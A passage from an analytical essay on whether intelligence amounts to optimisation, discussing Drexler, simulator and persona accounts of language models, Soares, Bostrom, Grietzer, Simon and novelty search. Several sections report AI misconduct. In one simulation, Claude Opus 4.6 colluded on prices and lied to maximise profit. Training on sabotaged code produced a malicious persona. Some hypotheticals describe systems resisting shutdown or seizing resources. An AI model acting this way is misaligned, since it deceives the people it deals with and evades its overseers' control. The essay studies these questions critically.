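In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI is better pictured as a growing collection of services, including services that develop new ones, than as one rational agent with a utility function. The collection can do almost anything people ask because it can produce new services as needed, but no single component has to be so versatile.

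Translation is Drexler's main example. A perfect translator would need to know about chemistry, sport, history and human motives. This knowledge would improve its translations, but its task would still be to turn one piece of text into another, and it would have nothing left to achieve once it had done so.

Such a system can satisfy the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite in support of steering. These conditions only rule out choices that no utility function fits. A system that never acts meets them, as does one that acts only once, because it has no second choice to contradict the first. So a superhuman translator can count as perfectly rational even if its utility function covers only the current sentence.

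Combining several rational systems does not necessarily produce one large maximiser. If one system proposes plans and another is rewarded for finding faults in them, their interests conflict, and there is no standard rule for adding their utilities together. Game theory also includes cases in which rational agents reach an outcome that they all like less than another they could have reached.

Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis for the same purpose. This thesis is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People usually cite it as a warning that a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible goal, but it also implies that such a machine could have the goal of translating one sentence.

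Optimising harder can then make a system safer, because fitting a machine closely to one task removes its ability to do others, just as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Drexler says the objective must be limited in space, time and scope, and must penalise resource use and side effects. In an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible chess would benefit from turning every available resource into chess-playing hardware. This stops being worthwhile once the objective penalises the use of computing time.

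Drexler calls these conditions natural for services. This is convincing for resources, since someone pays for the electricity, but less so for side effects, which the customer often doesn't bear.

### What training selects

An earlier version of Drexler's essay, from November 2025, was titled *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*. The revised version explains why people expect AI systems to want things. Every intelligence we knew before AI came from natural selection, which acts on whole organisms. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else animals can do. Gradient descent instead adjusts parameters to reduce errors on tasks, and developers choose designs and training data by how useful the resulting system is. The procedure never rewards a system for continuing to exist.

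Failure also has different effects in the two processes. An animal that dies without offspring passes nothing on, while even a useless intermediate version of a network helps to determine the next adjustment. Deployed copies of a network can also pool their experience. Vehicles in a fleet, for example, might share updates based on what each has encountered, so that the knowledge survives the loss of any one vehicle.

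Drexler argued in 2019 that reward in reinforcement learning is a signal for adjusting a system's parameters, not a goal that the system acquires. When DeepMind trained agents on many Atari games at once, the games scored points on incompatible scales, so researchers had to keep adjusting each game's scores separately to make them useful for training. If the scores had measured a single utility, rescaling one game's scores but not another's would have changed which results the agent ought to prefer. The 2026 essay adds that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often, or at all. A system trained by reward therefore does not necessarily seek reward, but these arguments leave open which goals, if any, training does give it.

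Drexler calls the usual result "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He compares AI systems with domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, often at the expense of their ability to survive in the wild. Dogs and cattle still have hunger and fear from their wild ancestors, however, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Drexler identifies a similar inheritance in language models, which learn from the writing of people who wanted to live and to gain power. He expects these learned patterns to depend on context and to be easier to change than an animal's drives, but the essay supports this empirical claim with reasoning and no experiments.

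A cruder argument for the same conclusion starts from the nature of computers. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out that a machine only follows instructions, and attributes any goal-oriented behaviour to its training. A commenter asked whether human brains do anything other than compute. If they don't, the argument would show that people have no desires either. Tracing a goal to training also doesn't show that the system lacks it, just as hunger is real even though it came from evolution.

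### Dividing the work, and the limits of the case

Large projects still need planning and action, and Drexler proposes to divide these as organisations do. If a city wanted a tram line, some models would draft alternative routes and others would criticise them. Officials would choose one, and other systems would carry out the work within a fixed budget and authority while others checked the results. A plan would have no effect until officials adopted it, so the planning models would not commit the city to anything, however intelligent they were.

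Drexler accepts that AI systems can behave in goal-directed ways, and that some do. He also accepts instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reasons to seek the same means, but only for systems that act on final goals about the future. He doesn't think services are safe by default. The 2019 report describes a hypothetical learning system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts, which might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid. In 2026 he worried most about systems that succeed at pleasing people in ways that damage their judgement, as social media already do.

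Drexler also argues that the burden of proof favours him, because his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs only some designs that stay within bounds. He is right about this when the question is what intelligence is, since one very capable system without goals of its own would show that intelligence doesn't require them. But the existence of safer designs wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because a single developer who prefers an autonomous agent can still build one. Drexler thinks such agents add surprisingly little value, but companies are building them anyway.

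### The model and its characters

Language models seem to fit Drexler's description when they answer questions, yet they can also write as people with all kinds of ambitions. The simulator account, from 2022, explains this by distinguishing the model from the characters in its text. Developers first train a model to predict how documents continue, and to continue a story well, the model has to represent what the characters believe and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example in which Linda asks her friend David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference.

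David has a goal in this story, but the model has no preference about who gets the job and could as easily write an ending in which his scheme fails. Similarly, a physics simulation uses the same equations to move a fox and the rabbit it is chasing, without having a goal for how the chase ends.

On this account, an assistant such as Claude is another character. Developers train the model further on dialogues between a user and "the Assistant" and reinforce the replies they prefer, so the model comes to simulate a character who would give those replies. This explains why training a model to slip security flaws into code can also make it express a wish to harm people, although the code mentions nothing of the kind. A person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. The same code doesn't have this effect when the user asks for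 insecure code in the training examples, because fulfilling a request is not a sign of malice.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all goal-seeking in a language model belongs to its characters. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims itself. At the other, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. Between these, training might produce a simple mechanism for choosing characters. For example, if developers reward a model for keeping users talking, it might learn to try one character after another until the user seems interested. No character would then have the goal of holding the user's attention, but the whole system would behave as if it had that goal.

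One experiment suggests that the operating-system picture is too simple. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in a user's voice offering one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. They then had the model continue the message from the point where the user reports the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the version of the model from before assistant training typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. A neutral simulator should have treated the coin as fair, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that was meant to be the user's.

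Since 2024, developers have relied much more on reward to train language models, especially on reasoning and on tasks with checkable results. This challenges the simulator account, because reward and prediction favour different behaviour. A model trained to predict a grandmaster's moves should reproduce the grandmaster's mistakes, which a model rewarded for winning should learn to avoid. Reward can also produce goal-directed play with no character to imitate, as when networks with random starting parameters became superhuman at chess and Go.

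Marks and colleagues accept that more training of this kind gives non-human forms of agency more opportunity to develop. But they did not find that the persona account predicted behaviour any worse during 2025, when such training grew substantially. They describe this as an intuition, and it comes from people who work with one company's models. Even if they are right, a simulator may behave safely for some reason other than being aligned with human aims, as WillPetillo (2025) cautions in *Simulators vs Agents*. In that case, one character's good behaviour is limited evidence of how the next will behave.

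### Searching for a chess move and recalling one

The simulator account is about whose goal a system is pursuing. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), the AI researcher Beren Millidge considered when the optimising takes place. Direct optimisation searches for an answer when the problem arrives. Amortised optimisation learns a mapping from problems to solutions beforehand and then applies it.

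A chess program of the first kind takes the position s, looks ahead along the possible lines of play, and estimates the value V(s,a) of each move a. It plays

a = argmax V(s,a)

which means the move with the highest value. A program of the second kind is a network f with parameters φ. Its developers collect many positions sᵢ with good moves aᵢ and choose the parameters that minimise the total error L:

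φ* = argmin Σ L(f(sᵢ; φ), aᵢ)

During a game, the network calculates f(s; φ*) in one pass and plays the result. The first program maximises again at every move, while the network finished minimising before the game began.

"Amortised" means that the computing done in training is spread over many later uses. Suppose a search takes 1,000 units of computing per move, while a network takes a million units to train and one unit per move afterwards. After about a thousand moves, the network has used less computing in total. But with unlimited computing, the search finds the best move, while the network only gets better at matching its examples. If those examples come from club players, a network that matches them perfectly plays like a club player.

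Many systems combine the two. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, networks suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, so the search can skip most branches and stop early. People seem to switch between the methods, relying on habit for familiar tasks and planning when a problem is new and they have the energy.

By Yudkowsky's measure, the network that plays in one pass is an optimiser, since it reliably reaches winning positions. But it considers no alternatives and scores no outcomes, so as a claim about mechanism it is better to call it the product of an optimiser. The difference appears when the objective changes, as in losing chess, where players try to get rid of all their pieces. The search program can play this as soon as somebody gives it the new rules and a new way to score positions, while the network keeps choosing moves that used to lead to checkmate until somebody retrains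 it. Millidge expects a similar difference in safety, because a direct optimiser with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before, while an amortised one tends to stay close to its training examples.

Language models fit this division less neatly. Training gives them a mapping from text to text, yet a user can change their objective with a sentence. The models can also write out their reasoning and build on it, which Millidge regards as a basic form of direct optimisation. He doubted that a powerful search could develop within a single pass through the network, because the number of steps is fixed, but thought one might form across several passes if earlier outputs included notes for later passes. Models that reason at length before answering now work in much this way.

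Millidge also argued that no language model could write a textbook from the year 2100, because it would only learn to write what people today imagine such a book contains. That is true of models trained only to predict text, but training against a checker removes part of the limit, because a solution can pass the check even if nobody has written it down before.

### Long tasks and wanting

Soares argues that a highly capable system cannot stay free of goals, because success on long tasks and "wanting" are nearly the same thing. He defines wanting by behaviour, so a system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of a blender, which nobody would say wants to blend apples. We might start to speak of its goals if it threw out the oranges someone had put in, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself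 in, whatever was happening inside it.

Long projects involve too many surprises to plan completely in advance. Even ten experiments with yes-or-no results have 1,024 possible combinations of results, and real projects can unfold in far more ways. A system that finishes such projects must therefore notice when something has gone wrong and find another way to the same goal. If it changed its goal after every setback, it would rarely finish anything. Soares finds this connection between completing long projects and persistently pursuing a goal almost tautological.

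His second claim, which he admits he argues for even less, is that the aim a system holds on to may differ from the one its developers trained it for. For example, evolution shaped people to reproduce, but they invented contraception. A capable system with an unintended aim would treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle to that aim.

The first claim is hard to deny, but the danger comes from the second. One critic replied that a model may adapt to obstacles because one user asked for X, but another user can ask for Y, so people control what it "wants" through the prompt. A person or program could also ask a model at every step which action would best advance X. The model would then help finish a long project without carrying an aim from one question to the next. Defenders of Soares answer that the combination of the model and the program questioning it does carry the aim, and that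 this combination acts on the world. They are right, but the combination is dangerous in Soares's sense only if it also resists being redirected.

The chess program Stockfish shows that a skilled system does not automatically resist being turned off. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how Stockfish steers toward winning, but makes an exception for an opponent who turns the program off, which Stockfish does nothing to prevent. It keeps trying to win whatever legal move its opponent makes, but does not respond to events outside the game.

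A system that works in the wider world has more opportunities to be persistent. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. This supports Soares's first claim, since the model found its own ways round the obstacles to profit. It doesn't support the second, because the goal of maximising profit came from the instructions.

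### Whether prediction needs steering

Drexler's translator and the simulator account both rely on systems that predict without pursuing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this remains possible once prediction becomes very good. To predict the physical world, a system may need new theories, and it may need experiments to test them. While building the apparatus, it may discover that it needs stronger magnets and have to change its plan. Even without equipment, it has to choose which thoughts to pursue and in what order, and Yudkowsky and Soares count this as steering too.

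A review in the magazine Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, answers that a predictor which cannot run experiments is still a predictor, only a less accurate one. The logarithmic score measures how much accuracy is lost. Suppose two theories of a new alloy are equally likely, and a part has a 90% chance of cracking under one and a 10% chance under the other. Without a test, the best forecast is 50%, and the penalty is 1 bit. After an experiment that settles which theory is true, the average penalty falls to 0.47 bits, so a forecaster who cannot experiment does worse by about half a bit.

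This answers the claim that prediction must involve acting on the world, but it doesn't remove the incentive to let a predictor act. Anyone who values the missing half bit has a reason to give the predictor a laboratory. Under Drexler's division of labour, the predictor could instead propose an experiment, and others would decide whether to run it. That could provide the same accuracy, but more slowly, and some customers might care more about the delay than the safeguard.

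The point about choosing thoughts is harder to dismiss, and Reason does not address it. A system working through a difficult proof must abandon failing approaches and return to the problem, which is steering by any reasonable standard. But it can steer towards an answer and stop once it finds one. The review is less convincing when it says that language models have no goals and that the parts of AI agents which set goals and plan use traditional, interpretable techniques. In the simulated business, the trained model itself chose to collude and lie.

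The review also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition, because if intelligence includes steering, every intelligent system shapes the world. The objection is fair against anyone who argues from the definition alone. But Yudkowsky and Soares count moving chess pieces on a board as steering, so their definition does not by itself imply that a system has goals beyond its task.

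### Goals that end with the task

Drexler and Soares agree that an AI system can pursue a goal through many obstacles. They disagree about whether a goal that a user supplies and the system drops when the task ends is enough to support the optimisation view.

Neither Yudkowsky's formula for intelligence nor Legg and Hutter's depends on who supplied the goal or whether the system keeps it afterwards. Drexler's services can therefore score very highly on both. His case is compatible with both definitions, but it refutes the inference that a system with a high score must have a lasting goal. The warnings about superoptimisers depend on that inference.

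How reassuring this is depends on what counts as the end of a task. A translation is over in seconds, but "run this company" has no natural end, and an agent given that instruction has reasons to secure money and stay in operation for as long as the instruction stands. Drexler's safeguards work best when someone divides such a job into short pieces with a decision between them. Each decision takes time, so competing companies have a reason to make the pieces longer.

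Human behaviour offers some evidence that agents need not defend even their long-lasting goals. People may start a business to sell apple pies and close it when the pies stop selling, without trying to preserve the goal of baking. One reply is that the owners wanted money all along, and that this more durable aim explains why they gave up the pies so easily. Drexler in effect proposes that people keep the durable aims and give machines only goals like selling pies. Testing whether a particular machine works like this would require withdrawing its goal before the task was finished and seeing whether the machine gave it up.

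## Intelligence as judgement about what to pursue

In Drexler's division of labour, people choose the aims and machines achieve them. This treats choosing aims and achieving them as separate abilities, and most definitions of intelligence, including Yudkowsky's and Legg and Hutter's, cover only the ability to achieve aims. On a rival view, judging what is worth pursuing is a large part of intelligence, and in many activities people can make that judgement only while doing the work.

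### Skill with means

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave this separation its best-known form. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis, which Drexler also used, is that this skill puts almost no limit on an agent's final goals, the goals it pursues for their own sake. A highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal. Bostrom thinks such a goal would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

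His main argument is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, works equally well whether the numbers on the roads stand for minutes, fuel or money. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover which goals are worth having, and that this discovery would move it to adopt them. The philosopher David Hume would have rejected the last step, because he held that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire.

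Hume's view supports Bostrom's argument, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if Hume was wrong, and believing that counting sand is pointless would give a machine some motive to stop, the machine might have a stronger desire to keep counting. It might also be extremely intelligent without ever forming that belief, or work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

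The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a harder case, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit called this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be intelligent, since he may plan flawlessly to satisfy his preference.

This answer follows from the definition, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks that intelligence includes responding to good reasons. Bostrom defends the definition on the grounds that skill with means matters most for predicting what a system will do, and that a machine that lacked some higher kind of reason could still be very powerful. That is a good reason to study skill with means, but it does not show that judging ends is a different ability, because the definition already excludes judging ends from intelligence.

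The thesis is also modest, since it concerns what is possible, not what builders could easily make or are likely to make. Bostrom allows exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complex goals, and an intelligent one that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also observes that people often let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. If he is right, much human thinking goes into working out what to want, which his definition leaves out.

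### Mathematics as a practice

Peli Grietzer goes further in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026), arguing that rational people have no final goals. He starts with the thinking that people do as part of a good life. If this thinking were valuable only in itself, it would be a kind of ritual, yet mathematicians want to advance mathematics and gymnasts practise flips to get better at them. If it were valuable only for its results, it would be hard to say where the good of such a life lies. Talking openly with a friend, for example, both deepens the friendship and is much of what the friendship consists of.

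Grietzer concludes that people act within practices, and his main example is mathematics as the mathematician Terence Tao describes it. Tao lists many qualities of good mathematics, such as elegance, rigour and strong theorems. Work that is good in one of these ways tends to lead to work that is good in others. The best work also builds on earlier achievements and prompts later ones. Tao thinks that mathematicians recognise such work partly by an "undefinable sense" that it is on to something.

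Évariste Galois's work of around 1830 fits this description. Galois explained which polynomial equations can be solved using square roots, cube roots and higher roots, and in doing so introduced groups, a way of describing symmetry. Later mathematicians used groups in geometry and number theory. They also came to value results about abstract structure, which earlier algebraists had little reason to look for because they mostly wanted formulas for solutions. Good mathematics is therefore good partly because it leads to more good mathematics, and the standard for judging it develops along the way. Tao thinks the standard should depend on the state of each field and that mathematicians should keep debating it.

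Grietzer offers this only as one essential feature, since it would be circular as a definition. He compares it with health. A healthy tiger will usually still be a healthy tiger in five minutes, and the same is true of a healthy human. This is part of what health means, but it cannot be all of it, because we can tell a healthy tiger from a healthy human.

The qualities Tao describes promote one another, and Grietzer takes this as evidence that they belong to a single real standard. People argue similarly when they defend quantum physics by pointing to the technology it made possible, without meaning that the technology is all it is worth. Someone who separates means from ends could accept everything Tao observes, including that following the sense of being on to something reliably produces elegant proofs and strong theorems, and still conclude that perhaps only the proofs and theorems have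 value and the sense is a useful guide to finding them.

This accurately describes how people argue, but it is a weaker test of what deserves their effort, because worthless activities can sustain themselves too. Astrologers, for example, train more astrologers, who build on their teachers' work. Grietzer partly guards against this problem by requiring that excellence go along with simpler qualities that people can judge separately, and he admits that bad work can also spread.

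### "Promote x x-ingly"

Grietzer defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources. In a practice that can flourish, actions that score high by its standards reliably, though not always, lead to more high-scoring actions. People devoted to such a practice follow the formula "promote x x-ingly". Mathematicians, for example, advance mathematics by doing mathematics, and people who care about kindness try to make the world kinder by kind means. An earlier post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, applies the same formula to peace and science.

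The formula restricts how people may pursue what they value. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, who has argued that scientists devoted purely to spreading the truth would sometimes commit fraud. A scientist who was sure of a theory might invent data to convince the doubters. Some such scientists would be wrong, and the invented data would hide their mistakes. If scientists all try to spread their theories only through good research, colleagues can test the work, and the theories that spread are more likely to be true.

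The restriction would lead to much worse results if acting well were a poor way to get them. Grietzer therefore adds a condition, material efficacy, which requires that the most excellent thing a mathematician can do as a mathematician also be roughly the most effective at producing excellent mathematics in future. In his example of a case where this fails, a billionaire promises $100 billion to mathematical research if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. The long division would do more for mathematics than any theorem, but it would not be excellent mathematics.

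### Whether the practitioner is a maximiser

Defenders of the optimisation view can reply that a devoted mathematician still maximises something, even if it is only a complicated utility function that counts both how things are done and what results. Grietzer concedes in a footnote that this redescription is possible. He also says that people in a practice try to optimise the total score of their actions by means of high-scoring actions, and he sketches a utility function for virtues such as kindness. The function adds a value for the present action to a value for the expected total kindness of the agent's later actions. Both values are capped, with a tighter cap on the second.

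One way to fill in this sketch is to rate the kindness of the present action, k, from 0 to 10. Future kindness, K, then adds 2K/(K + 100), which never quite reaches 2. Suppose an agent has three options for the day:

| Option | Present kindness, k | Future kindness, K | Practitioner's score | Plain total, k + K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a sick friend | 9 | 100 | 10.0 | 109 |
| Take a first-aid course | 8.5 | 400 | 10.1 | 408.5 |
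| Swindle a pensioner to fund years of charity | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 1,000,001 |

The practitioner gives up a little kindness today to take the first-aid course, because it will make later kindness easier. But no amount of later charity can make up for the swindle. An agent that simply maximised total kindness over time would commit the swindle if enough later charity came of it.

Both agents maximise, so the remaining difference is in what they maximise. Grietzer calls an agent consequentialist if, roughly, changing only its own action and keeping the rest of history fixed makes little difference to the value it assigns. Swindling the pensioner instead of visiting the friend lowers the plain total by 8 points out of a million, but those 8 points are most of the practitioner's score. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so the fact that one fits the practitioner shows little. This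 one is informative because anyone can write it down beforehand and use it to predict that the agent will refuse the swindle.

However, the refusal depends on the choice of limits. If future kindness could add up to 100 points instead of 2, the swindle would beat the first-aid course by 101 to 88.5. Grietzer gives no rule for choosing the limits beyond making the second one tighter. The Lurie case shows why the choice matters, since most people would probably want Lurie to spend an hour on long division for $100 billion, but almost nobody would want the swindle.

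A second difference is that the quantity to be maximised may have no meaning outside the practice. Philosophers can ask whether an argument would advance their subject. But if ancient Greek philosophy was a supreme achievement, should we fill the universe with civilisations that each reproduce it? Grietzer thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers, and that doing philosophy never requires answering them. Defenders of optimisation can accept this, because an agent needs to rank only the options it has. They have more trouble with a standard that develops. They can say that Galois's successors were maximising "whatever mathematics turns out to value", but nobody in 1830 could have used this objective to choose a problem.

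These arguments are compatible with defining intelligence as optimisation if the ordering can rank ways of reaching an outcome as well as outcomes. But we can no longer expect, as a general rule, that a better optimiser will use any means that works. A cleverer practitioner would find better ways to be kind and would still refuse the swindle. Grietzer has not refuted the orthogonality thesis, despite his title, since he grants that single-minded optimisers may also be a natural kind of agent.

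### Whether a machine could have a practice

Grietzer makes the bolder claim that "promote x x-ingly" is a stable structure for any agent that learns, including AI systems. When an agent succeeds by acting kindly, the success reinforces its habit of acting kindly. An agent that pursues a goal by every available means risks strengthening habits that later work against the goal. His example is a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy and pays it more for every plot it reports. The essay supports this claim with reasoning and proposals for training, but reports no experiments.

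A reader of the Substack version of Grietzer's essay objected that Grietzer never considers what a machine's own nature is. If its nature is to optimise, the reader wrote, the formula reduces to "optimize optimization optimally", which rules nothing out. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the x in the formula is supposed to come from a practice such as mathematics, regardless of who or what practises it. The reader also made a stronger point, that if machines have excellences of their own, someone has to explain why these should resemble human virtues.

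The boundaries of a practice are also unclear. To do their work, a mathematician might pick up a pen, take the bus to the office or buy amphetamines, but not all of this is doing mathematics. An AI mathematician might open a programming tool, search for new papers or seize the planet's computers. Grietzer thinks that mathematics has natural boundaries that would exclude the last of these, but calls the question complex. He relies on general virtues such as honesty and respect to govern how an agent gets the resources its practice needs, so most of the safety would come from those virtues and little from the love of mathematics.

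### Stopping at good enough

The practitioner in the table still picks the option with the highest score. Herbert Simon, whose work with Newell treated problem solving as search, doubted that people do even this. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows almost everything relevant, has stable and orderly preferences, and can calculate which option ranks highest. Real people lack the information, time and computing ability, so Simon proposed that they satisfice: they set an aspiration level and search until an option meets it. They raise the level if good options turn up easily and lower it if the search keeps failing.

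Suppose someone is looking for a flat, and flats come up one at a time with qualities spread evenly from 0 to 100. A satisficer who takes the first flat rated at least 80 will view five and end up with a 90, on average. If we subtract 2 points for each viewing, the satisficer nets 90 − 10 = 80. Someone who views twenty flats and then takes the best will get a 95 on average, but nets only 55 after subtracting 40 points for the viewings.

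An optimiser who counts the cost of searching would not view twenty flats either. Its best policy is to take the first flat that reaches the level r at which one more viewing would gain, on average, exactly what it costs. For these flats the average gain is (100 − r)²/200, and setting this equal to the cost of 2 gives r = 80. This optimiser takes the same flats as the satisficer, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them choose.

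The optimiser and the satisficer differ in what they have to know. The optimiser calculated 80 from the cost of a viewing and the spread of quality on the market, while the satisficer may have started at 70 and raised the level after seeing several good flats. Simon describes a similar choice in management science, in a passage quoted in Quotewise's *Herbert A. Simon*. One can simplify the world until its optimum is computable, or keep a more realistic model and accept a decision that is good enough and takes a reasonable amount of computation. He thought neither approach was better in general.

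Satisficing does not become full optimisation once we account for the time and effort spent thinking, because that calculation also takes time and effort. To find the best stopping level, the optimiser must study the market, and deciding how long to study it requires another calculation. At some point the optimiser has to act on a figure that nobody has optimised, which the satisficer does from the start.

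Satisficing is still optimisation in the broad sense of choosing something higher in a ranking. Compared with taking the first flat on the market, getting one from the top fifth scores at least 2.3 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. But a satisficer who has found a flat that scores 81 has no reason to keep looking for one that scores 95. The slogan that intelligence is optimisation covers both satisficers and maximisers, so it is a poor guide to how far an intelligent system will go to find a better option.

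### A maze without a goal

A satisficer knows what would count as success, but Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested a search that has no such information. They thought that scoring a search by how close it gets to a goal can lead it astray. In a Chinese finger trap, for example, pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and escaping starts with pushing them together.

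Their experiments used simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, using six sensors that detected nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the exit. An evolutionary program made random changes to the networks, let each robot move for a fixed time, and bred from those with the highest scores. In one version, robots scored higher the closer they finished to the exit. The mazes had dead ends close to the exit, so a robot stuck in one scored well.

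The other version, novelty search, scored a robot by how unusual its finishing place was:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here ρ(x) is the novelty of robot x. The sum runs over the k robots that finished nearest to it, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were novel at the time. The distance is the square of the straight-line distance between finishing places. With k = 3, a robot in a crowded dead end might have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, and so score 2. The first robot to get round a new corner might have squared distances of 100, 121 and 169, and so score 130. Once other robots begin to finish there, finishing in that place gives a lower score.

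As a control, Lehman and Stanley also ran the program with random scores. These were the numbers of runs that produced a robot able to reach the exit:

| Maze | Closeness to the exit | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while the search that rewarded closeness needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness did no better than choosing at random. Novelty search also did better with a simulated two-legged robot, which walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 when the score was distance. More than 40% of the distance runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait.

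*Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) repeated the comparison on three mazes. Novelty search succeeded 50, 23 and 14 times, while the search for closeness to the exit succeeded 50, 0 and 0 times. The main result is solid for mazes of this kind, which Lehman and Stanley chose because they mislead a search for the exit.

### When novelty fails

Novelty search failed most clearly in the maze with two outer walls removed (last row of the table), where robots could wander into empty space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. Lehman and Stanley concluded that novelty search works best where the surroundings limit what a robot can do. They also pointed out that it doesn't refine the solutions it finds, and suggested tuning them with an ordinary optimiser.

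Success also depends heavily on how the experimenters describe behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, robots in different parts of the maze counted as the same, and success in the hard maze fell to 11 runs out of 40. Yet a grid that divided the maze into just four squares still worked, because it grouped only robots that had finished near one another.

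Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, proposed as an explanation that treating two robots as the same saves effort if their descendants have similar chances of success, but discards a promising robot if they don't. Their experiments in mazes and an artificial test problem largely supported this. So somebody has to know beforehand which features of behaviour matter for the task, though not how they matter. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) notes that novelty search can do poorly when the range of behaviours is vast or includes features unrelated to the task, and adds a score for doing the task to address this.

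### Novelty as another objective

Lehman and Stanley describe novelty search as having no objective, but they also write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) likewise defines its goal as collecting novel solutions by maximising a novelty score. At each step the program ranks the robots and breeds from the best, which is optimisation by any ordinary definition. Unusually, the ranking keeps changing, because a finishing place that scores high at first scores low once the archive contains many robots that ended there.

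Novelty search can still be described as having a fixed objective if we rank whole archives instead of single robots. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, argues that the archive spreads out to cover the space of possibilities while keeping its members well apart. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, call these aims "meta-objectives". This description can be tested. If novelty search were endlessly divergent, as its advocates had said, it would keep reaching new territory. Wiegand ran a simplified version in an unbounded five-dimensional space, and in every set-up with a breeding population, the search stopped extending its coverage within 500 generations.

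The same redescription helps explain why novelty search struggles in large spaces. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) report that it tends to sample the range of behaviours evenly, and doing so takes a great deal of computation as the number of dimensions grows. Bowman and Grindrod found that an archive grown by random changes in six dimensions had a packing density of about 0.005, compared with 0.37 for the best possible arrangement.

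Novelty search therefore fits the view that intelligent search optimises something, but it is a counterexample to the advice to choose the result one wants and optimise for that. It also shows that a system's internal score can differ from what an observer would say the system achieves. A search with random scores solved the hard maze in 10% of runs, so a success there counts as 3.3 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. Novelty search solved it in almost every run, and an observer who saw only the results would conclude that it was excellent at seeking exits, although nothing in its score refers to the exit.

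Much of the judgement about what to pursue stayed with the experimenters. They described each robot by where it finished, which suits a maze, and checked whether it had reached the exit. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that it is hard to say in general what makes one description of behaviour better than another. One could compare descriptions by how many good solutions they lead to, but that would bring back the objective that novelty search had abandoned.

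## When a system counts as an optimiser

Novelty search counts as an optimiser once someone finds a suitable quantity for it to maximise. The triviality objection is that such a quantity can be found for any system. A function that gives 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else makes the system a perfect maximiser. If everything optimises something, calling intelligence optimisation does not distinguish intelligent systems from other systems, such as bricks.

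In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved that any deterministic system can be interpreted as optimal, even when we consider how it would behave in many situations and not just what it did once. In their framework, an observer may attribute any goal and any beliefs to a system, provided that its behaviour would give it the best possible chance of success if those beliefs were true. The observer can always suppose that a deterministic system believes the first departure from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its prospects, and given that belief, its actual behaviour is the only optimal one. Leike and Hutter's rigged reference machine makes AIXI keep to a foolish policy in much the same way.

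McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a belief would ever help to explain a real agent, but their framework cannot rank it below a more sensible one. The objection therefore defeats any definition that accepts every goal that fits. Defenders of the optimisation view need a further condition. Some base it on what an observer gains by attributing a goal, and others on what the system physically does.

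### Attributing a goal only when it helps

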